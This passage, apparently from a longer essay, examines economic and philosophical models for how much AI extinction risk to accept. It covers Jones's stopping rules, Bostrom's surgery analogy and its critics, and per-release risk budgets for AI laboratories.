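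### When to switch the AI off

Call consumption per person today 1, the growth rate with AI g, and the yearly hazard of extinction δ. After T years of AI,

consumption: c = e^(gT)

chance of survival: e^(−δT)

To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c every year for ever. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life and death counts as zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

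e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects her choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). The left side is the expected loss from running the AI a little longer, and the right side is the gain from a little more consumption. Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns this into a stopping rule. She should run the AI as long as

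δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American. A standard value for the life of a 40-year-old is 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars for each of 40 remaining years. That is about six times yearly consumption per person, which is about 40,000 dollars.

At 10 per cent growth, then, the AI is worth switching on only if the hazard is below 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. How long it should run depends on how fast life gains value as people get richer. Jones compares three utility functions, each with a constant chosen so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today:

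risk aversion 1: u(c) = 6 + ln c

risk aversion 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

risk aversion 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

With a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

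With log utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, for v to reach 10. With a risk aversion of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so consumption must rise by only 57 per cent.

At a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, a year of life is already worth too much for the faster growth to justify the risk, so all three planners choose not to start. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the planner with log utility could do anything from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to shutting the AI down immediately.

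The planner with log utility accepts more total risk when the yearly hazard is lower, because she runs the AI for longer. At a hazard of half a per cent a year, she runs it for 140 years and accepts a 50 per cent chance of extinction. At a tenth of a per cent, she runs it for 940 years and accepts a 61 per cent chance. With a risk aversion of 2, the total risk is at most about 5.4 per cent, whatever the hazard.

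This planner already counts all the later years that extinction would cancel, but she switches the AI off only because her utility function is curved. If utility were proportional to consumption, a year of life would always be worth one year's consumption, and at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction she would never switch the AI off. Expected consumption would grow by 9 per cent a year while the chance that humanity had survived fell towards zero, as in Cowen's game with the Earth.

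### Two logarithms, two verdicts on ruin

Kelly's gambler and Jones's planner both maximise the expected value of a logarithm, but the gambler refuses every bet that could leave him with nothing, while the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. They differ because the logarithm of wealth falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, whereas Jones's model assigns extinction a finite utility.

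The gambler's logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity at ruin. The planner's utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, but her model treats extinction as a separate outcome with a utility of zero, six units below life today. Her utility from consumption, 6 + ln c, reaches zero at about a quarter of a per cent of today's level, or 100 dollars a year. Below that she considers people worse off than dead, so she would rather risk extinction than sufficiently extreme poverty.

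Jones calls the zero for death a "free normalization", and he is right that adding the same constant to every outcome changes nothing. The substantive assumption is the gap of six between life today and death. A larger gap makes the log planner more cautious:

| Gap between life today and extinction | Highest yearly hazard at which AI starts | Years of AI at a 1% hazard | Risk accepted at a 1% hazard |
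|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 40 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row, where the penalty for extinction is infinite, matches the Kelly criterion. But the planner would also refuse the one-in-three gamble if she thought extinction was two-thirds worse than Jones assumes.

The evidence for the gap of six comes from decisions about small risks, such as whether to take a slightly dangerous job for slightly higher pay or whether a safer road is worth its cost to a government. That evidence counts against an infinite penalty, but it is a much weaker guide to very large risks. With log utility and a gap of six, a person should accept a one-in-three chance of dying immediately in return for twenty times her present consumption for life. Few people would, and those who would refuse have a more sharply curved utility function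 than the logarithm. With a risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so no amount of consumption justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent.

The evidence also does not concern the death of everybody. Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify lower limits.

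People would also disagree because some are richer than others, and a single planner's answer does not show this disagreement. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4 per cent a year for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 per cent.

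### Trading cancer for extinction

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment of deployment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, growth is 10 per cent for ever, and mortality may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. The deployment thresholds are

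| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth raises the threshold by only about two percentage points. Halving mortality raises it by 24.

The figures in that row come from total discounted future utility per person alive today, which is 325 without AI and 342 with 10 per cent growth. The planner therefore accepts a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. If mortality also halves, the total is 458 and the threshold is 29 per cent. Lower mortality without extra growth would give 438, enough to justify a 26 per cent risk. Growth adds little because people's utility is already near 6 and can't exceed 7, while every additional year of life is worth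 at least 6. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) says that we don't need "a 4th flat screen TV", and that only the total risk matters because each person dies either of cancer or of AI.

The argument does not depend on log utility, and a cautious person can accept it for selfish reasons. But it holds only if the AI halves mortality, and it counts the whole improvement as a benefit of the AI. If ordinary medical research would eventually halve mortality too, taking the risk only brings the improvement sooner.

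### Counting future generations

In the first model, caring about future generations does not change the planner's decision. Future people would lose their lives if the gamble failed and enjoy the higher consumption if it succeeded, so counting them multiplies the loss and the gain equally. Counting them lowers the threshold only if they would lose more from extinction than they would gain from AI. For example, the planner might add a future population as large as the present one to the loss but leave its extra consumption out of the gain. The gap would then double from 6 to 12, and she would refuse a 1 per cent hazard even with log utility.

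The second model allows such an imbalance because consumption also grows without AI. Future people would be rich anyway, so AI benefits them less than it benefits us. When Jones reduces the discount rate, the extinction-risk threshold for a singularity with a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. In that limit the planner accepts no risk of extinction, as under the growth rule, even though each life has a finite value.

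When mortality is halved, the same change in discounting raises the threshold from 30 to 91 per cent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. This lowers the planner's effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent, which makes the future count for eleven times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on endless population growth. In a simpler case Jones offers, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who does not discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

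Both figures assume total utilitarianism, which values additional years of life equally whoever lives them. They also assume that refusing this AI means giving up longer lives permanently. The second assumption matters a great deal to someone who takes the long view, because a safer AI fifty years later would bring nearly all the same benefits to everyone born afterwards.

### Slower growth and the option to wait

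The assumed growth rate may be too high. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing very rapidly but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a baseline. At 5 per cent growth, the highest acceptable hazard under Jones's rule is 0.83 per cent a year, so even the planner with log utility would reject the 1 per cent hazard.

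Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason why the danger might come before the growth. Production is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so tasks that humans still do slowly hold back the gains from automating the rest. Damage works the other way, since breaking one link can be enough. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little for growth and still help somebody attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the early years the hazard could then be high relative to the growth, which is when Jones's rule says to stop. (Jones had finished this paper when Anthropic approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in its Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026).)

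In a forum post that extends the 2023 paper, Houlden (2024) adds growth outside AI to the first model. Consumption rises by 2 per cent a year after the planner switches AI off, and the risk builds up over time. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the time the planner runs AI from 37 years to 15. AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have grown richer without it. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, a planner with log utility never switches AI on if she discounts the future by 1 per cent a year or less. With a risk aversion of 2, she switches it on only if she discounts the future by more than 7 per cent a year.

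Houlden also lets the planner pause while researchers make AI safer. Suppose research reduces the hazard by about 10 per cent a year. A hazard of 2 per cent, at which all three of Jones's planners give up AI, would fall below the 1.7 per cent limit in less than two years. But a pause also delays the growth. For an AI that brings 30 per cent growth at a 1 per cent hazard, Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the hazard by a twentieth or a tenth. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4 per cent to a gain of 3.27 per cent, and is a loss in most cases.

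When the planner could choose the length of the pause, the best choices included 5 years, which cut the hazard from 1 per cent to 0.6, and 13 years, which cut it to 0.27. The original post concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and the planner either had weakly curved utility or discounted the future very little. In August 2025 Houlden reported that, because of an error, the code had returned the best choice near its starting point instead of the best overall. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses in cases where the table had shown none, so citing the original post as evidence that cautious planners shouldn't pause relies on the error.

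### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planner can also pay to make the AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

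In the main example, AI brings a single 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones counts only people alive today and finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Adding one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent, though it was zero in a third of them. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1 per cent probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

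These percentages don't fit the example's inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 134,000 dollars per person, but it reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life. The formula measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year blocks of income, as if the two units were equal. If both are measured in years, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the planner in the main example should spend nothing.

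Jones's broader conclusion holds up better for larger risks. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, in the same model with consistent units, the planner should spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year on safety. At 1 per cent, the planner should spend a little under 3 per cent if they count one future generation. These results depend on how far spending reduces the risk, and Jones's figures for that are guesses.

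### Counting the zeros

The economist Justin Wolfers brought this kind of reasoning to a general audience in September 2026, with a newsletter that asked how much readers would pay to prevent an AI apocalypse. In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), his producer asks whether slowing AI down would mean losing America's enormous bet on it. Wolfers answers that people should get more comfortable with losing that bet. He puts the investment at a year or two of GDP growth, but would measure the possible benefits and catastrophe in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

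He is right that investors' losses are a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction. But the comparison doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because the benefits of AI are also far larger than the investments. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) roughly estimate those benefits in *One Quadrillion Dollars*. If AI permanently raised American productivity by 50 per cent, it would add 15 trillion dollars a year, worth about 300 trillion today. At 10 million dollars each, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth 3,400 trillion. With the first total as the gain G and the second as the loss L, the formula G / (G + L) gives a deployment threshold of about 8 per cent.

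The choice of utility function dominates Jones's results, but it matters much less if the gain from AI is smaller. For a single gamble that raises consumption 55-fold, the thresholds for extinction risk are 40 per cent with log utility, 14 per cent with a risk aversion of 2, and 8 per cent with a risk aversion of 3. For one that raises consumption by half, they are 6.3, 5.3 and 4.4 per cent.

By the same estimate, waiting a year would cost 15 trillion dollars in lost output, so a one-year pause is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.44 percentage points. This cost doesn't include deaths during the year from diseases that the AI would have cured.

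## Bostrom's patient: when waiting is fatal too

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a sufficiently advanced AI might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from these deaths. His earlier work did much to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he rejects comparing the launch of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette.

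Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small but growing risk of death, whereas someone who declines to play Russian roulette avoids the danger. The operation may kill her at once, but if it works she gains many healthy years. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die before finding one.

### Forty years against 1,400

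Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. These people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such 20-year-olds die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

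(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent

This is the deployment threshold G / (G + L) again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". Even if success added only 20 years, the threshold would still be 33 per cent. The threshold depends more on everybody getting the extra years, which one commenter doubted. If only 3,000 billionaires got them, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the threshold would fall to about one in 80,000. Another commenter objected that the calculation leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude.

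Bostrom claims only that, under his assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. The paper's table of such thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". But when a commenter took the claim to mean that such a risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so could be highly misleading, because the calculation ignores much that matters. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

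### Waiting for a better surgeon

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the launch risk while people wait. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. If the launch takes place after t years, the expected number of years a person has left is

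E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 per cent. The option to wait therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 19 per cent.

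| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, an error a commenter found by rerunning the model.) The waits are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow and can be short when it is very fast.

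A model that counts only the living would not justify postponing the launch forever, as long as research keeps making progress. One commenter worried that it would, because each year's population would again have about 40 years left to live. But the risk threshold for launching stays the same while the risk keeps falling towards it.

Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people also discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best delay rises to 11.3 years. With discounting, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 years without a launch count as about 18, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as life without one, instead of 35 times as much. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best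 delay drops to 6.7 years.

Finally, Bostrom lets each additional year count for less than the one before, which brings the delay back up to 8.4 years, with a launch risk of 21 per cent. His utility function, based on studies in health economics, is years of life raised to the power 0.74. The curve is gentle, and without discounting it lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97 per cent to 93. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with his utility function would also refuse, but she would accept a chance to double her remaining life at any risk of death below 40 per cent. With logarithmic utility, launching today would be unacceptable at any risk, as with Kelly's gambler.

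Safety research may also go fastest once the system is finished and researchers can study it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25 per cent for the following year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 20 or 50 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it is 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years. Both pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so their lengths depend more on the assumed schedule than on facts about AI.

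The general advice is more robust than the numbers. If research goes faster once there is a finished system to study, a pause just before deployment achieves more than an equally long pause years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by pushing the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

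### One per cent for the species

Bostrom's 19 per cent comes from the rate at which individuals die, but humanity as a whole does not die at 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom cites a simpler model, published by Binder in 2021, which considers only whether humanity survives. It includes a background hazard h, the yearly probability that something other than the AI causes extinction, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. A successful superintelligence removes this hazard. If the launch takes place at time t with risk p(t), humanity's chance of lasting survival is

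S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

If humanity waits a little longer, another disaster may strike first. Per year of waiting, this reduces the chance of a successful launch by h(1 − p), as a proportion of the chance of getting that far. Over the same year, research raises it by rp. The best moment to launch is when these are equal:

h(1 − p) = rp, which gives p / (1 − p) = h / r

So the best time to launch is when the odds of catastrophe at launch equal the background hazard rate divided by the rate at which launch risk falls. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, those odds are 1 to 100, which is a risk of 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

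If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, it takes 30 years to get there. Humanity has about a 3 per cent chance of dying out from other causes in the meantime, but its overall chance of survival is 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it launches immediately.

Since m₁ is tiny, Bostrom's threshold is close to m₀ / (m₀ + r), which is Binder's formula with a different hazard. The limits of 19 per cent and 1 per cent therefore differ almost entirely because a person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times the assumed yearly chance that humanity dies out. Two people who agree about everything to do with AI could still set limits that differ by a factor of 19 if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants humanity to last.

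Nobody knows the background hazard, so 0.1 per cent a year is only an illustration. The threshold would be about 0.1 per cent if the hazard were 0.01 per cent a year, and about 9 per cent if it were 1 per cent a year.

A government that expects its enemies to destroy it would assign a higher hazard to waiting than humanity as a whole faces, so it would launch sooner. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. Suppose a technique cuts the launch risk from 25 per cent to 15 per cent. Someone who accepts a risk of up to 19 per cent will now launch, even though humanity would be more likely to survive if everyone waited until the risk was 1 per cent.

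### When every path ends in ruin

If humanity never launches and faces a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and it eventually dies out with probability one. Launching is a single, larger risk that ends the yearly one if humanity survives it.

The time-average argument is a reason not to take a small chance of ruin again and again. Here the people who never launch are the ones doing that, so the argument counts against waiting. The growth rule can't rank the two options, because both score minus infinity. Refusing every risk of ruin would rule out both, so people have to choose by comparing the hazards.

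One way to break such ties, mentioned with the economists' counterexample, is to choose the option with the smallest total chance of ruin. Here that gives Binder's answer, which is to launch when the risk is about 1 per cent. But the rule can also lead to reckless choices. If the launch risk were stuck at 99 per cent, the rule would still favour launching immediately, because a 1 per cent chance of lasting survival is better than none. Humanity would give up the thousand years it could otherwise expect. Someone maximising the expected number of years would take that gamble only if success brought more than 100,000 years.

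Eventual ruin is also certain only if the background hazard never falls towards zero. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the total chance of extinction over all future time would be about 13 per cent. Launching at a higher risk than that would be worse than never launching. So anyone who uses other dangers to justify a risky launch needs to show both how large those dangers are today and that they will last.

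There is no such doubt about individuals, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. Bostrom's analogy is sound on this point, at least when applied to one patient at a time.

### Separate deaths and a shared one

For the patient, dying on the operating table is no worse than dying of heart disease on the same day, but the two may be very different for everybody else. About 62 million people, or 0.76 per cent of the population, die each year, so a launch with a 0.76 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths as one ordinary year. But in an ordinary year people die separately, so their children and students outlive them and new people are born, whereas a launch that kills everyone leaves nobody to carry anything on.

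A thousand independent agents differed from a thousand with a shared flaw in the same way, except that here nobody is left to absorb the loss. In Bostrom's models, as for Jones's planner, the two kinds of death are equivalent. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* based an objection on this footnote, comparing two bargains. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, are certain to die, and the remaining quarter of a billion live for 1,400 years. Each person faces the same odds in both, so the simple model values them equally. The commenter expects almost everyone to find the second bargain horrible. Yet the first is worse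 for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He added that the second bargain leads to very unequal outcomes, which many people think are bad in themselves. Both are good reasons to object to the second bargain, but neither addresses the point about survivors.

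The commenter who compared the two bargains also calculated how a modest concern for later generations would change the timing. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans launch after 8 months, at a risk of 19 per cent, and can expect to live for 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they would wait 11 years. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 6 per cent, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. This small departure from Bostrom's assumption removes about two-thirds of the risk, so his early launch dates are a poor guide for anyone who doesn't fully share that assumption.

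### Who signs the consent form

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a launch exposes eight billion people to the risk at once, and they don't all have the same prognosis. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. By his formula, at 10 per cent progress a year, somebody with five years left should want to launch at any risk below 65 per cent, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent.

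The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he considers the support of a solid majority a reasonable condition. He doubts that Bostrom would get it. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject 95 per cent, 20 per cent and even 1 per cent. One could answer that they misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls that a form of paternalism and does not favour it at such odds.

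Bostrom had answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the trade-offs. That fairly describes what a model is for, but it leaves open what to do when some patients refuse and the surgeon must operate on everyone or no one.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, which surprises him because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future. He calls Bostrom's explicit statement of this limit a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say he was only working out where one perspective leads, while people in a hurry to build superintelligence cite his results. Forum critics similarly objected that Bostrom presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without adding that it depends on a particular moral view. One argued that,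 by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on any faint hope of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it deserves some weight alongside other ethical theories, in what he calls a moral parliament. He conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic accepted this but answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right that the models assume indifference to extinction. When another commenter mentioned the common wish that the world not end, Bostrom said it belonged in a separate analysis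 of extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

Several critics pointed out that surgery may not be the only treatment, since ordinary medical research might also extend life. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is, but he models its effect and agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though he considers it slow so far. If such progress raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the now-or-never threshold would fall only slightly, from 97 per cent to 93, but the risk at which it is best to launch, with 10 per cent progress a year, would fall from 19 per cent to 8. Bostrom told one commenter that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

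## A laboratory that releases one model after another

Bostrom's patient has one operation, but an AI laboratory may release several models a year. A limit that looks strict for one release can allow a large risk over a series. If each release carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, the chance of getting through 50 releases is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60 per cent

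A risk budget works in the opposite direction. Somebody first decides how much total risk to accept over the whole series and then divides it among the releases. For a total risk P and n equal releases, the ceiling p on each one satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − P, which for small risks gives p ≈ P / n

A budget of 1 per cent over 20 releases therefore allows about 0.05 per cent each.

| Number of releases | Chance of surviving them at 1% each | Ceiling per release for a total of 1% |
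|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.02% |
| 240 | 9% | 0.004% |

The shares need not be equal. Suppose a laboratory has used 0.4 percentage points on its first eight releases and has 0.6 left for the other twelve. If it uses 0.08 on an unusually valuable ninth model, the last eleven must average about 0.047. The total stays within one percentage point only if the laboratory holds the later models to that lower average.

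Expected-value reasoning leads to the same ceiling if the risk of each release is weighed against the gain from that release alone. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 99 times the gain from the whole programme of 20 releases. The formula G / (G + L) then gives a threshold of 1 per cent for the programme. A single release brings only a twentieth of that gain, so the loss is 1,980 times its gain, and its threshold is 1/1,981, or about 0.05 per cent. Applying the programme's 1 per cent threshold to every release is a mistake, and an easy one to make, because people usually talk about the benefits of AI as a whole and not model by model.

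If each release brings a gain worth 1/99 of what a catastrophe would destroy, 1 per cent is the correct risk threshold for the first release. But 50 such releases would bring 50 times the gain, so the same formula would allow a total risk of up to 34 per cent across all 50. As in Cowen's game, anyone who finds that intolerable should reconsider accepting a 1 per cent risk for a single release.

### When the risks add up to a finite total

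A laboratory might have no last release in mind. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the risks of successive releases, and the risks are independent, then

chance of surviving them all = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For small risks, the chance of surviving every release is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …). As long as no single release is certain to be fatal, this chance is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total. A constant risk, however small, adds up to infinity, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth with each release, the total is 10 per cent and the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent.

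The infinite case is a poor guide to any actual series of releases. Suppose the risks of successive releases are 1 per cent, a half of 1 per cent, a third of 1 per cent, and so on. These add up to infinity, so catastrophe eventually comes with probability one. But the chance of surviving a thousand releases is still 93 per cent, and it falls to a half only after about 10³⁰ releases. A series whose risks add up to just 70 per cent would be far more alarming. The condition mainly shows that a laboratory that keeps releasing models must keep reducing the risk, and a budget shows by how much.

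More capable models may make this difficult. Suppose each new model would be 30 per cent more dangerous than the last with the same safeguards. If one laboratory's better safeguards remove 25 per cent of the danger each time, the risk per release changes by a factor of 1.3 × 0.75, or 0.975. Starting at 0.05 per cent, the risks of an endless series of releases then add up to 2 per cent. If a second laboratory's safeguards remove only 20 per cent each time, the factor is 1.04 and the sum grows without limit. After 50 releases, the total risk is 1.4 per cent for the first laboratory and about 7 per cent for the second.

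In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of building AI depends on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they will hold it back. He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that the risk need not be constant, so a long series of releases could be survivable. But choices can also increase the risk, and a laboratory with a fixed threshold allows the same risk with every release.

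The risks may not be independent either. Suppose a laboratory's safety methods have an even chance of working perfectly, and if they don't, each release carries a 2 per cent risk. The first release again has an average risk of 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving 50 releases is 68 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the risks were independent, and the chance of surviving for ever is 50 per cent instead of zero. A shared cause helps the laboratory because each safe release is some evidence that the methods work, whereas it was a disadvantage for the company whose thousand agents could all fail at once.

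All of these calculations assume that the danger from one model has ended by the time the next arrives. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If each effect lasts a year, 50 releases carry a total risk of 0.5 per cent. If the effects are permanent, because copies of old models stay in circulation, the total over the same 50 years is about 12 per cent.

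Under a constant threshold, ruin is not inevitable if the releases stop or if they make other disasters less likely. For example, if a release carries a 0.05 per cent risk but cuts a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year by a tenth, the reduction would offset the release's risk within five years.

### Several laboratories and one world

A catastrophe caused by any one laboratory would affect everyone, so a risk budget for one laboratory does not protect people from the others. Anthropic published the first safety framework for advanced models in 2023, and 11 more companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. If each of the 12 companies gave itself a budget of 1 per cent, the total risk would be about 11 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent with 20 releases each, the companies would have to limit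 the risk from each of the 240 releases to about 0.004 per cent.

There is no obvious way to divide it. Equal shares per company would encourage companies to split in two, and equal shares per release would favour whichever company releases most. A new company would also need a share, which would have to be taken from another company's.

A laboratory that stays within its share might also make things worse if its rivals don't. Suppose its next model carries a risk of 0.05 per cent and a competitor's carries 0.10 per cent, for a total of 0.15. If the laboratory withholds its model, the competitor might rush to win its customers and let its own risk rise to 0.16 per cent, which is more than the original total. The laboratory should withhold its model only if it expects the competitor's risk to rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. But every laboratory can use this argument to justify a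 release, and if they all do, none of them will withhold a model.

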